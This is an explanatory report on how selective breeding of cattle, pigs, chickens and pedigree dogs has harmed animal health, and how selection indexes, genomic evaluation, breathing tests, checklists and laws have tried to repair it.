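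Cows run short of energy for a while after calving because their milk production rises faster than their appetite, and they make up the difference from body fat. Better feed can help, but only if they can eat and digest enough of it.

The theory does not mean that every gain in output must harm the animal. Minnesota's small cows gave as much milk as the large ones and lasted longer, probably in part because a smaller body needs less upkeep. After 13 generations of selection, a yearling Line 1 Hereford weighed about 900 pounds, compared with 750 in 1935. Fertility and calf survival fell, but they returned to normal when breeders crossed the cattle with other Herefords, so inbreeding was the more likely cause. The Herefords' weight rose by only 20%, however, while the chickens in Zuidhof's trial became more than four times as heavy.

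Some harms have more direct causes than a shortage of energy. A chicken's legs have to carry a much heavier body while the bones are still growing. Broad-breasted turkeys have trouble mating naturally, as McGreevy and colleagues note, and more feed would not fix this.

### The bull with half a million lost calves

Popular sires have also spread hidden defects in dairy cattle. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had daughters that gave exceptional amounts of milk. Artificial insemination let farmers breed him so widely that he had about 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. Roughly 14% of the breed's genes eventually traced back to him.

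Chief carried one faulty copy of APAF1, a gene embryos need to develop. Embryos with two faulty copies die. *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1* (Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the mutation had caused about 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. The University of Illinois, where some of the researchers worked, estimated that the extra milk from Chief's genes was worth $30 billion over the same period.

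By these figures, the extra milk from Chief's genes was worth about 70 times the losses from the mutation. But without Chief, farmers would have used other good bulls, so the true gain from choosing him was smaller. If farmers had known about the mutation, they could have avoided mating carriers with each other and had nearly all of the milk without the losses.

Farmers had little chance of noticing it. If 5% of bulls and 5% of cows are carriers and mating is random, it kills one embryo in 1,600. The farmer sees only a cow that needs inseminating again, which often happens for other reasons. Geneticists found the problem in 2011 by searching the DNA records of many thousands of Holsteins for stretches of chromosome that were common in single copies but that no living animal had in two.

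The dwarf gene and Chief's APAF1 mutation spread for different reasons. Judges liked an effect of the dwarf gene itself, so they would have favored it in any bull. The APAF1 mutation could spread without raising milk yield because Chief's other genes raised it. Similarly, a hidden mutation that stunts Fleckvieh calves became about ten times as common after breeders widely used one carrier bull, according to *A frameshift mutation in GON4L is associated with proportionate dwarfism in Fleckvieh*.

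### Is a scale safer than a judge?

Judges' preferences change with fashion, but units of weight don't. Cattle judges went from preferring frame scores below 1 to preferring 10 within about forty years, while a kilogram of chicken was the same in 2005 as in 1957. A measured yield also gives breeders in different places the same target, and exhibitors can't use straw to improve it as they can an animal's appearance.

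But measuring one trait exactly doesn't show breeders what is happening to the others. The Nebraska researchers could count fully formed piglets almost without error, but they counted dead piglets the same as live ones. In this respect measuring yield is no better than show judging, since a judge at least looks at the whole animal and might mark down a lame one.

Leaving a trait out of the breeding goal can do more harm when the chosen trait is measured accurately, because selection then changes the chosen trait and any correlated traits faster. Chicken companies could weigh huge numbers of birds and breed from the heaviest within months.

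Still, records make the damage easier to find. Chief's mutation was discovered because laboratories had tested so many Holsteins, and the Minnesota herds and the old chicken strains let researchers measure what selection had done. Beef breeders in the 1950s had an incentive to hide dwarf calves, since admitting to one could ruin the price of a herd.

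## How did livestock breeders repair their targets?

Livestock breeders kept selecting on measured traits, but some changed what they measured or how they combined the measurements. Their main tool was a method for ranking animals on several traits at once. The American geneticist L. N. Hazel showed how to do this in 1943, before much of the damage occurred, but dairy breeders kept selecting for milk without counting fertility for another sixty years.

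### The selection index

A farmer who wants more milk from fertile cows could set a minimum for each trait, but would then reject an outstanding milker that narrowly missed the fertility cutoff. A selection index lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in another. It gives every animal a single score:

I = b′x = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here x is the list of the animal's measurements, each expressed as a difference from the herd's average, and b is the list of weights. The farmer's real goal is the animal's total genetic merit, H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, where each g is a breeding value and each a is what one unit of improvement in that trait is worth. Nobody can observe g directly. The best weights are therefore the ones that make I follow H as closely as possible:

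b = P⁻¹Ga

P is a matrix, or table, of the measurements' variances (how much each one varies among animals) and covariances (how much each pair varies together). G is the same kind of matrix for the breeding values, and a is the list of values. Multiplying by P⁻¹, the inverse of P, is the matrix version of dividing by P, and it prevents double counting when two measurements overlap.

Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists what a breeder must know to solve this: the relative economic value of each trait, its standard deviation and heritability, and the correlations between traits, both measured and genetic. Breeders have only estimates of these, and Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) calls the index built from them the Smith-Hazel index. It judges an index by its accuracy, the correlation between I and H, and notes that accuracy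 is a fair comparison only between indexes with the same goal. An index can be very accurate and still do harm if the economic values in a are wrong.

### What it costs to stop fertility falling

Suppose that in an invented herd, milk yield has a heritability of 0.30 and fertility one of 0.05. Their genetic correlation is −0.4, and their phenotypic correlation, the one between the measurements themselves, is zero. If each trait is in standard deviations, P has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it drops out and b = Ga. The diagonal of G holds the two heritabilities, and the covariance is −0.4 × √(0.30 × 0.05), or −0.049. For any pair of weights, the gains in one generation are

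yield: i × (0.30b₁ − 0.049b₂) / √(b₁² + b₂²)

fertility: i × (−0.049b₁ + 0.05b₂) / √(b₁² + b₂²)

where i is the selection intensity. Selecting on yield alone (b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0) gains 0.30 of yield per unit of intensity and costs 0.049 of fertility. A farmer who breeds from the top fifth, with an intensity of 1.40, would gain 0.42 standard deviations of yield in a generation and lose 0.07 of fertility.

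For fertility to hold level, 0.05b₂ must equal 0.049b₁, so the two records need nearly equal weights. The yield gain then falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Working backward through the formula shows what a farmer would have to believe to choose those weights:

| Value of fertility (yield = 1) | Weight on yield | Weight on fertility | Yield gain | Fertility gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.056 |
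| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.049 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.035 |
| 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

If a farmer values a standard deviation of fertility as much as one of yield, this formula gives the fertility records almost no weight, and fertility falls as fast as it would without them. To hold fertility level, the farmer would have to value it about 3.5 times as highly as yield. In the first row, where fertility has no value, its weight is negative because a cow that conceives poorly is slightly more likely to carry genes for high yield.

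A trait can therefore keep getting worse even when it is included in an index. One reason here is that a single fertility record is weak evidence of a cow's genes. The usual measure of how good such evidence is is reliability, the squared correlation between an estimated breeding value and the true one. Reliability is 0.05 for a cow's single record in this herd, but about 0.56 for a bull with records from 100 daughters. With better information, a farmer can protect fertility while giving up less milk.

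### The recovery of dairy fertility

The first American selection index for dairy cattle, published in 1971, put 52% of its weight on milk and 48% on fat. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that cows in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than cows in 1964. In Minnesota, two lines of cows were kept under the same management. Fertility stayed level in the genetically unchanged line but fell along with the national average in the line selected for milk.

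The index, now called Net Merit, gained two health-related traits in 1994: productive life, which measures how long a cow stays in the herd, and somatic cell score, a sign of udder infection. Fertility and ease of calving followed in 2003, according to *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004). The fertility trait was daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in a 21-day period.

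American dairy fertility declined until the mid-2000s and then began to improve, as Peñagaricano, Schlesser and Sterry (2023) describe in *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era*. The 2003 revision came at about the right time to contribute, but it can't explain all of the improvement. A bull chosen under the new index in 2003 would have had no milking daughters until about 2006. Selection for productive life had already favored fertile cows indirectly, since farmers often cull a cow that fails to conceive. Many farmers also use hormones to time insemination, which can raise pregnancy rates without any genetic change.

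The evidence for a genetic recovery is stronger after 2009, when the United States began official genomic evaluations. Geneticists estimate the effects of many thousands of DNA markers from animals with known records, then add up those effects for a calf that has no records yet. Breeders no longer have to wait for a young bull's daughters to give milk. Genomic evaluation helps most with traits of low heritability, such as daughter pregnancy rate (about 4%), for which an animal's own records are nearly useless.

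García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, examined the national Holstein database seven years after genomic selection was introduced. The average age of the sires of bulls had dropped from about seven years to less than two and a half. Genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health went from close to zero to strongly favorable. Annual genetic gains rose by 50 to 100% for yield and tripled or quadrupled for traits of low heritability. These are trends in estimated breeding values, so better barns and feed are unlikely to explain them.

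Breeders got this without giving up overall progress. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the average Net Merit of new Holstein bulls rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and $85 a year after 2011.

The US Department of Agriculture revises the weights every few years to follow prices and new data. USDA (2025) gives the current weights for young Holstein bulls. A negative weight means that less of the trait is better.

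| Trait or group of traits | Share of Net Merit |
|---|---|
| Butterfat | 31.8% |
| Protein | 13.0% |
| Productive life | 13.0% |
| Body weight | −11.0% |
| Feed eaten beyond what the cow's size and yield explain | −6.8% |
| Survival of cows | 5.9% |
| Fertility (four traits) | 5.4% |
| Calving ability | 3.3% |
| Milk volume | 3.2% |
| Somatic cell score | −2.6% |
| Shape of udder, feet and legs | 1.7% |
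| Resistance to six diseases | 1.5% |
| Survival of heifers | 0.8% |

The negative weight on body size charges large cows for the extra feed they need, which reverses breeders' long-standing preference for size.

Daughter pregnancy rate makes up only 2.1% of the total. On the slightly different measure USDA uses for historical comparisons, the trait's share rose from 7% in 2003 to a peak of 11% in 2010 and is now 3%, partly because the index has since gained other fertility traits. USDA expects a decade of selection on the current weights to add about 1,540 pounds to a cow's genetic merit for milk and almost eight months to her productive life, while lowering her daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 percentage points. The share of inseminations that succeed should rise by about two percentage points. These changes are close to the last row of the invented example, where yield rises and fertility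 stays about level.

### Counting piglets on day five

Pig breeders had a simpler problem, because their measure of litter size included piglets that died within hours. In 2004, Danish breeders of Landrace and Yorkshire pigs began selecting for the number of piglets alive five days after birth.

In an invented example, one sow has 18 piglets and loses 4 by day five, while another has 16 and loses 1. A breeder who counts piglets at birth prefers the first sow, but one who counts living piglets on day five prefers the second, which has 15 to the first sow's 14. The later count equals the number born multiplied by the share that survive, so it rewards larger litters only when more piglets live to day five. Breeders who use it also don't have to decide separately how much weight to give a percentage point of mortality.

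Nielsen, Su and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Selection for increased number of piglets at day five after farrowing* that selection had increased litter size and reduced piglet mortality in both breeds. In the Nebraska experiment, litters had also grown, but more piglets had died.

Putz and colleagues (2015) note that most piglets that die before weaning do so within a few days of birth, but that it is unclear why the Danes chose day five. A later count would include more deaths, but it would also depend more on the piglets' own genes and, because farmers often move piglets to another sow, on the nurse sow. Putz and colleagues suggest day ten as a possible compromise. A count of living piglets on any day does not measure the health of the sow that has to feed them.

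### Selecting whole cages of hens

Breeders of laying hens had to decide whether to count each hen's eggs or the whole cage's. In another invented example, an aggressive hen shares a cage with three others. She lays 280 eggs a year, while the hens she pecks and keeps from the feed lay 120 each. In a peaceful cage, four hens lay 220 each. A breeder who picks the hen that lays the most eggs chooses the aggressive one, though her cage produces 640 eggs and the peaceful cage 880. If her daughters inherit her temperament and live together, they will peck each other.

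Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested the alternative on a line of White Leghorns started in 1982. The hens in each cage were daughters of the same sire, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Because the hens shared many genes, the cage's performance reflected how those genes affected a hen's neighbors as well as the hen herself.

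Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Each hen placed in the cages laid an average of 237 eggs a year, up from 91. Most of the increase came from hens living longer, as their average survival over the year doubled from 169 to 348 days. The daily rate of laying rose by about a third, from 52% to 68%, and egg weight did not change. Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks, a common way to limit injuries from pecking.

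Muir called the speed of the improvement the most surprising result, with most of the change in survival complete by the third generation. Some of the improvement may have come from better conditions. The unselected hens lived one to a cage, so the experiment had no measure of how ordinary hens would have fared in group cages in the later years. Mortality among the unselected hens, which had no neighbors to peck them, was 9.1%, and the selected hens living in groups ended up dying no more often.

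### Why fast-growing chickens remain

All of these repairs addressed harms that also cost the farmer money. Dead hens lay no eggs, and a cow that fails to conceive has to be inseminated again. Net Merit assigns a cost of $98 to a case of mastitis, which covers treatment, labor, discarded milk and lost yield, but not the cow's pain. USDA acknowledges that animal welfare may be a goal of society but gives it no monetary value in the index.

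Lameness in meat chickens costs the producer less, because a bird that walks badly for its last week can still reach slaughter weight. McKenna (2026), in *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow*, traces today's birds to a national contest that an American supermarket chain proposed and the US Department of Agriculture sponsored. The 1948 winner's chickens gained weight fastest, reaching three to four pounds in just over twelve weeks. American chickens now average 6.6 pounds at 47 days. McKenna writes that most of the biggest companies considered the resulting heart and leg problems acceptable.

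Breeders already have hybrids that grow more slowly and have a more balanced shape. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, recommended limiting chickens' growth to 50 grams a day. The American average is about 64. The advice is not binding, and slower growth costs more. *“Better Chicken” Is Not Justice For Chickens* (Herbivore Club, 2026), a blog post that opposes chicken farming altogether, cites a Wageningen study of six European countries in which the European Chicken Commitment raised farm costs by about 19%. This welfare standard requires more space and natural light as well as slower-growing breeds, so the breed accounts for only part of the increase. A gradual change is also awkward because processing plants are built for birds of uniform size.

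Campaigners have therefore tried to get buyers to pay for slower-growing chickens, with mixed results. Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026), written by the head of the campaign group Anima, reports that Dutch retailers have dropped fast-growing breeds, that every German supermarket has promised to do so by 2030, and that Norway's chicken industry will stop using them by the end of 2027. In Denmark, 40% of the chickens sold in shops are slower-growing, and nine political parties have pledged to work toward a ban. But about nine in ten chickens eaten in Britain still come from fast-growing breeds, although the supermarket Waitrose switched completely in 2025.

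Companies can also easily drop a pledge. KFC in Britain and Ireland, which buys an estimated 40 million chickens a year, signed up in 2019. Compassion in World Farming's *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens* accuses it and 17 other restaurant chains of having broken their pledge by 2026.

In England, the charity The Humane League UK went to court instead, arguing that the government had misread a 2007 regulation by allowing fast-growing chickens. The regulation lets a farmer keep an animal only if its genes and physical traits give reason to expect that it can live without harm to its health or welfare. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case, *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State*, in December 2024. The judges did not decide whether keeping such chickens is legal, because the two sides disputed the scientific evidence and the charity was no longer asking them to.

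The judges did interpret the rule strictly. A farmer cannot use higher productivity to justify keeping a breed whose genes can be expected to harm it. In an index, by contrast, enough extra meat can outweigh any amount of lameness. But the rule covers only harm that better conditions cannot prevent, and lighting and crowding also affect how well chickens walk. Anyone using the ruling against a particular breed would still have to separate the effects of its genes from those of its living conditions.

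### Inbreeding in Holsteins

Net Merit also omits how closely a bull is related to the rest of the breed. It scores each animal separately, and breeders across the country use the same scores, so they tend to choose bulls from the same families.

Genomic selection speeds up breeding. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that in French Holsteins, annual genetic gain rose by 33% while the generation interval halved. The gain per generation must therefore have fallen by about a third, so the faster progress came entirely from shorter generations. Even if each generation adds no more inbreeding than before, twice as many generations in a decade will add about twice as much.

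*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* puts the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins at 0.12 for animals born in 2011 and 0.15 for those born in 2016. The estimates are based on long stretches of DNA in which an animal's two copies match. The increase of 0.03 in five years is about half of what a mating between first cousins would produce. Holsteins are still much less inbred than the average dog breed.

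DNA tests help farmers avoid the worst results. Wiggans and Carrillo report that American evaluations now identify carriers of 27 recessive conditions, so farmers can avoid mating two carriers, and that farmers can also check how closely a cow and a bull are related. Planning matings this way protects the next calf but does not bring back gene variants the breed has lost. Peñagaricano and colleagues warn that inbreeding is now rising faster than in the past and that its long-term effect on fertility deserves more attention. Crossing restored fertility in the Line 1 Herefords, but it requires less closely related cattle.

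## Have new breed standards and health tests made show dogs healthier?

In August 2008 the BBC broadcast *Pedigree Dogs Exposed*, a documentary about inherited disease in pedigree dogs. Researchers and vets had been publishing similar warnings for decades, but Proschowsky and colleagues write that many people regard the film as the point when the public began to worry. Since then the Kennel Club, now called the Royal Kennel Club, has rewritten breed standards, brought vets into its shows and set up a breathing test for flat-faced dogs. It is much harder to find out whether these reforms improved the dogs' health than to see how they changed the rules.

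### Softer words in the standards

In 2009 the club substantially revised the standards of the Bulldog, French Bulldog and Pug to discourage exaggeration, and it has amended them several times since. Before 1987, a Bulldog standard said of the skull "the larger the better". Under the current British standard, the head should look "moderately short from back to point of nose" and the muzzle should slope upward, "although not excessively so". This wording means a Bulldog's face can be too extreme, but judges still decide what counts as "moderately" short.

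The Kennel Club and the charity Dogs Trust commissioned an independent inquiry into dog breeding from the biologist Patrick Bateson, who published it in 2010. He recommended an independent council to advise on breeding and a system for collecting diagnoses from vets' computers, to show how common each disease was in each breed. Researchers need such figures from before a reform to tell whether it worked.

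The revised standards have this problem. *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* describes the revisions' effect on the population as unclear. To measure it, researchers would need the muzzle lengths of comparable dogs from before and after 2009. They could also compare British Bulldogs with American ones, whose standard still specifies an "extremely short" face.

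A breed standard's wording alone seems to have little effect, at least when judges and breeders don't act on it. The best clue is that so few French Bulldogs have the open nostrils their British standard has long specified, even though show-line dogs are heavily over-represented among those examined.

### Vets and forms at the ringside

Since 2012, best-of-breed winners in certain breeds have had to pass a vet's check before competing for best of group. At Crufts, the Kennel Club's main show, vets turned away several winners in the first year, including the Bulldog and the Pekingese. At the next Crufts the winners of all 14 checked breeds passed, according to MRCVSonline's *High profile breeds pass vet checks*.

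Breeding cannot explain such a quick change, because many of the 2013 winners must have been born before the checks began. Judges may have avoided dogs they expected to fail, owners may have treated sore eyes and skin before the show, or vets may have become more lenient. The change may also be partly due to chance. Vets passed 330 of the 345 dogs they checked during the first year, a failure rate of 4.3%. At that rate, 14 winners would all pass about 54% of the time.

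The check is also narrow. Vets look for visible eye disease, lameness, skin disorders and difficulty breathing on the day. The Kennel Club's *Veterinary health checks* says the vet is not meant to judge conformation, so a dog with a very flat face can pass if it is breathing comfortably at the time. In 2016 a German Shepherd with a sloping back and apparent trouble walking won best of breed at Crufts, MRCVSonline reported in 2018, even though the breed was subject to checks. According to the Kennel Club's *What is Breed Watch?*, a winner in these breeds must pass before it can compete in the group, and the club will not confirm a champion title without a pass. These penalties concern prizes, and an owner can still breed from a dog that fails.

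The checks belong to a wider program called Breed Watch, which sorts breeds into three categories by their visible health problems. Category 3, the most serious, contains the breeds whose winners need a vet's check. In guidance reproduced in its *Breed Watch*, the Kennel Club tells judges never to give a prize to a dog that is visibly suffering, for example from obvious breathing difficulty or lameness. Judges of breeds in the two higher categories have had to report on the dogs' health after each show. In October 2024 the club made a new version of the health report form mandatory for judges of every breed at championship shows, as MRCVSonline reported.

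These forms may make judges pay more attention to health, but they are weak evidence of how healthy the dogs are. A fall in reported problems could mean that the dogs are healthier or that judges are noticing less. In the Swedish survey, far fewer judges than vets said they had seen flat-faced dogs with health problems, so judges' reports could easily miss most affected dogs.

### Who takes the breathing test?

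In 2019, the Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge launched their Respiratory Function Grading Scheme, which is based on the 0-to-3 exercise test. Unlike the earlier reforms, it tests how well a dog functions and gives breeders a number to select on.

The Kennel Club uses the grades to sort possible matings into green, amber and red. It announced in *Kennel Club marks five years of breathing scheme and collaborates with CVS* that from June 2024 any mating with a grade 2 dog would count as amber, meaning a higher risk. The colours are only advice, whereas Danish law now requires breeding dogs of the three breeds to have a grade of 0 or 1. The Kennel Club has been stricter at its own show, Crufts. In 2025 it began to require a test for Bulldogs, French Bulldogs and Pugs there and excluded grade 3 dogs. In *Kennel Club updates RFG Scheme Crufts entry criteria*, it extended the exclusion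 to grade 2 dogs from 2026.

Few owners have their dogs tested. The highest rate in any year was 3.1%, for Pugs born in 2023, and among French Bulldogs it has stayed below 1%. But tested dogs have more puppies than others, so the share of litters with a tested parent is higher. In the first half of 2025, 33.8% of registered Pug litters had at least one tested parent, compared with 26.9% for Bulldogs and 9.5% for French Bulldogs. Both parents had been tested in 17.5%, 13.2% and 4.3% of litters, respectively.

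Tested male French Bulldogs sired an average of 7.9 litters, compared with 4.8 for untested sires. An owner who plans to use a dog often at stud has more reason to test him, so the difference doesn't show that breeders prefer tested males.

Show breeders have their dogs tested much more often than other breeders do. The British analysis scored each dog from 0 to 8 according to how many of its parents and grandparents had won show awards, counting parents twice. With each extra point, the odds of being tested rose by 71% in Bulldogs, 85% in Pugs and 97% in French Bulldogs. Even among dogs with the maximum score, only 10 to 19% had been tested.

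Among tested dogs, the odds of clinically significant BOAS were higher in colors that the breed standard does not recognize than in standard colors, by a factor of 1.9 in French Bulldogs, 2.9 in Bulldogs and 3.6 in Pugs. The color itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the same color can be standard in one breed and not in another. Breeders who ignore the standard may also select less for health, which would support the club's view that show breeders are ahead of other breeders on health. But few dogs in non-standard colors were tested, and this comparison cannot show whether show dogs have become healthier over time.

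### Have the grades improved?

Among all dogs tested, 15.6% of French Bulldogs, 18.9% of Bulldogs and 19.8% of Pugs had clinically significant BOAS (grade 2 or 3). In Liu's earlier sample, the figures were between 51% and 65%. The British analysis, whose lead author works for the Royal Kennel Club, lists an early response to selection as one possible reason for the gap, along with differences between the samples.

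Selection can explain very little of it. Tested French Bulldogs that went on to breed had an average grade of 0.60, compared with 0.89 for those that did not. With a heritability of 0.45, the breeder's equation predicts an improvement of only about 0.06 of a grade per generation. Differences in weight probably matter more. In the new data, 17% of the Pugs were obese, compared with 61% in Liu's sample, and obese dogs have 3.8 times the odds of clinically significant BOAS.

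Voluntary testing could account for much of the rest. Suppose that half the 1,000 dogs in an invented breed have BOAS. Owners test 4% of the healthy dogs but only 1% of the sick ones, because they expect a bad result for those. The tested group then has 20 healthy dogs and 5 sick ones, so its BOAS rate is 20%, compared with 50% in the whole breed. Nobody knows how large this bias is in the real scheme, but the geneticists agree that the true share of affected dogs is probably higher than their figures.

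Comparing the scheme's earlier and later results is somewhat fairer, because the same kinds of owners probably took part throughout. The results added in 2023 and 2024 are the totals in the Kennel Club's *Annual health report 2024* minus those in its *Annual health report 2022*.

| Breed | Share at grade 2 or 3, up to 2022 | Share at grade 2 or 3, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 18.3% of 903 | 21.1% of 450 |
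| French Bulldog | 15.2% of 1,250 | 16.2% of 581 |
| Pug | 22.5% of 521 | 15.9% of 328 |
| All three | 17.7% of 2,674 | 17.7% of 1,359 |

Overall there was no change. Only Pugs improved by more than chance would easily explain, and with three breeds compared, chance alone would produce a difference that large in at least one breed about one time in twenty. Selective breeding is an unlikely explanation, because Pugs were the only breed in which the dogs used for breeding did not have significantly better grades than the rest of the breed. The number of Pugs tested rose from 124 in 2023 to 204 in 2024, so a different mix of owners may have had their dogs tested.

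But these figures don't show that the scheme has failed. The breeder's equation predicts that selection among tested Bulldogs would improve the average by roughly 0.02 of a grade per generation, and two groups of this size could differ by 0.09 through chance alone, so an improvement of the predicted size wouldn't be detectable yet in such data. A single grade is also an imperfect guide to a dog's breathing. Of 463 dogs tested more than once, 41% had a different grade at their last test than at their first.

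*Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* noted in 2024 that many countries had introduced breeding schemes against the syndrome, but that their effect on the breeds' health was still unknown.

The new Crufts rule will not show whether the breeds have become healthier. Compulsory testing could have shown how many of the dogs entered were affected, but the club now excludes dogs with grade 2 or 3, so the share of affected dogs at Crufts should fall to nearly zero even if the breeds do not change. It would be better to test a random sample of puppies from each year at the same age, including those from unregistered breeders.

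### Two new checklists

On 18 November 2025 a group of British parliamentarians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Animal Welfare (APGAW), launched the Innate Health Assessment for dogs of any breed. It has ten yes-or-no questions that people can answer without a vet or equipment. Webb (2025), in *‘Revolution’ hope as new canine health protocol launches*, reports that the questions cover features including skin, muzzle and leg length, spinal flexibility and bulging eyes. One question concerns merle, a mottled coat pattern linked to deafness and blindness in dogs with two copies of the gene. A dog must pass on at least eight questions, and APGAW advises against breeding from dogs that fail or buying their puppies.

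McGreevy and colleagues recommend the assessment as a test of whether a dog can function, but many of the questions are about the dog's shape. Muzzle length predicts how well dogs breathe much better across breeds than within a breed, so using the same limit on muzzle length for every breed makes sense if the aim is to move whole breeds toward longer faces.

The pass mark is harder to defend. Every question counts the same, so a dog with a too-short muzzle and bulging eyes can still pass if it has no other fault. Strengths offset weaknesses, as in a livestock selection index, but here straight legs can make up for a face that is too flat.

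Breeders can also assess their own dogs. Veterinary Practice's *Free innate health assessment tool for dog breeders launched* reports that breeders whose dogs score eight or more receive a free digital certificate to show puppy buyers. This gives breeders a reason to score generously. Buyers can repeat the checks if the seller lets them see the parents.

Before the launch, APGAW ran two pilots of an earlier version of the assessment with council inspectors, vets and members of the public, and concluded that people could use it easily. The pilots did not show whether dogs that pass, or their puppies, live longer or healthier lives, and the assessment is too new for anyone to know.

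In early 2026, campaigners warned that the assessment could in effect ban 67 breeds, including corgis and West Highland White Terriers, as Swansea Bay News reported. APGAW (2026) answered that 90% of those breeds would pass and that breeders could make the others less extreme. The veterinary charity PDSA (2026) supported the assessment's aim and complained of misinformation.

A petition on 38 Degrees calls the assessment a "blunt" tool that doesn't reliably identify inherited disease. That is true, since nobody can see a Cavalier's spinal cord or a recessive gene by looking at the dog. APGAW agrees that the assessment cannot find hidden conditions and says breeders should use it alongside other health tests. It defends the yes-or-no format, arguing that a more complicated tool would confuse the public.

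The Kennel Club supported the assessment in principle but said it would not require breeders to use it. In a statement that skinnydipper copied to a forum in *10 point checklist for healthier dogs*, the club called veterinary involvement "crucial" for consistent results and said it was developing its own "nose-to-tail" assessment. *Royal Kennel Club conformation assessment* (ShootingUK, 2 December 2026) describes the club's Veterinary Conformation Assessment, which scores dogs of any breed on 11 traits before they are bred. It costs £10 plus the vet's fee.

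| Reform | What people assess | Who assesses | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show vet check | Visible illness on the day | Vet | No place in the group competition |
| Breed Watch | Visible health problems | Show judge | A report to the club, and no prize for a dog that is visibly suffering |
| Respiratory grading | Breathing before and after exercise | Trained vet | Breeding advice, and no entry to Crufts at grade 2 or 3 |
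| Innate Health Assessment | Ten features, many of them shape | Anyone | Advice not to breed from the dog or buy its puppies |
| Veterinary Conformation Assessment | 11 traits | Vet | Information for the breeder |

A vet has less reason than a breeder to overlook a fault. The club also hopes that recorded scores will help breeders show progress. If the same vets scored enough dogs in the same way for several years, the club could measure whether body shapes were changing. But the fee may put off owners who expect a low score, so the results could have the same bias as the breathing grades.

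### Gradual change or faster change?

The Kennel Club argues that it changes breeders' behavior by working with them. In its response to an international paper on dog breeding, it cites health plans for all 223 breeds recognized in Britain and online tools that show dogs' test results. My Licensed Breeder's *The RKC impact review* describes the club's recent Breeding for Health report as focused on breeding culture, health tools and education, with no new rules.

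This caution has a practical reason. Only about 29% of British dogs are registered with the club, and breeders who dislike its demands can sell puppies without its papers. Those breeders would then be harder to reach with health advice. Some already distrust the club's motives. *Kennel Club Quietly Adds 14 Breeds to High Risk List* (Kanowski, 2026) reports that when the club extended respiratory grading to 14 more breeds in February 2026, some breeders and owners suspected that it wanted the money.

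Critics reply that the club has had plenty of time. APGAW published a report on pedigree dog health around the time of the BBC film and returned to the subject in 2023 because it had seen little progress. McGreevy and colleagues write that vets and breeders have largely ignored a 2007 call to breed for quality of life. In *The shape of suffering*, a report for the animal charity RSPCA, Brown, Bennett and colleagues (2026) say that the suffering persists and call for concerted action. Some of these critics also have a stake in the outcome. The vet Dan O'Neill, who designed the original Innate Health Assessment, is a co-author of the McGreevy review that recommends it.

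The club could select more strictly without crossing breeds or changing a standard. More than 75% of tested dogs in each breed have grade 0 or 1, so the British analysis suggests that breeders could exclude grade 2 dogs. If breeders tested every potential parent and bred only those with grade 0 or 1, the breeder's equation predicts an improvement per generation of about 0.06 of a grade in Bulldogs, 0.08 in Pugs and 0.12 in French Bulldogs. The Bulldog rate is about three times the current rate among tested dogs. At these rates, improving the average by one full grade would still take roughly nine to sixteen generations, and progress would slow as affected dogs became rarer.

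APGAW has drafted a law that would make it an offense to breed from a dog that has not passed the Innate Health Assessment. Unlike the club's rules, the law would also apply to breeders outside the club, who APGAW estimates produce 75% of British puppies.

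## Have legal limits and crossbreeding worked better?

The Netherlands, Norway and Germany have laws against breeding animals in ways that make them suffer. These laws cover every breeder, including the many who ignore kennel clubs. But an inspector can't work out from a general ban which Pugs may have puppies, so someone has to decide which dogs are too unhealthy to breed.

### The Dutch muzzle limit

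A Dutch decree of 2014 prohibits breeding pets in ways that harm their health or welfare. The agriculture ministry asked Utrecht University how to apply it to flat-faced dogs, and van Hagen (2019) drew up the criteria in *Fokken met kortsnuitige honden*. Proschowsky and colleagues report that since May 2020, breeders have had to get a vet to measure their dogs before breeding from them. The craniofacial ratio is one of six criteria, which the ministry later set out in its *Beleidsregel brachycephale honden* (2023).

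Ideally the ratio should be above 0.5, which makes the muzzle more than a third of the head. Vets could pass dogs somewhat below that during a transition period, but the working limit is 0.3. *A solution right under our nose* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ratio of 0.15 among 51 British Pugs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If Pugs' ratios follow a bell curve, only about one in 700 would reach 0.3.

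The Dutch kennel club, the Raad van Beheer, objected to using the ratio as a bar to breeding because some breeds could not continue under it. Its *Fokbegeleidingsplan kortsnuitige stamboomhonden* accepted nearly all the criteria and proposed to lengthen muzzles gradually by crossing breeds and admitting new dogs. According to a memo from the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Agro, the minister rejected the plan in 2020. The club had wanted an exception for parents with ratios below 0.3.

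The government still defends the limit. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, it called the ratio the most objective and best-supported measure of inherited skull deformity. It also argued that using only a rival test would let people breed from dogs with BOAS.

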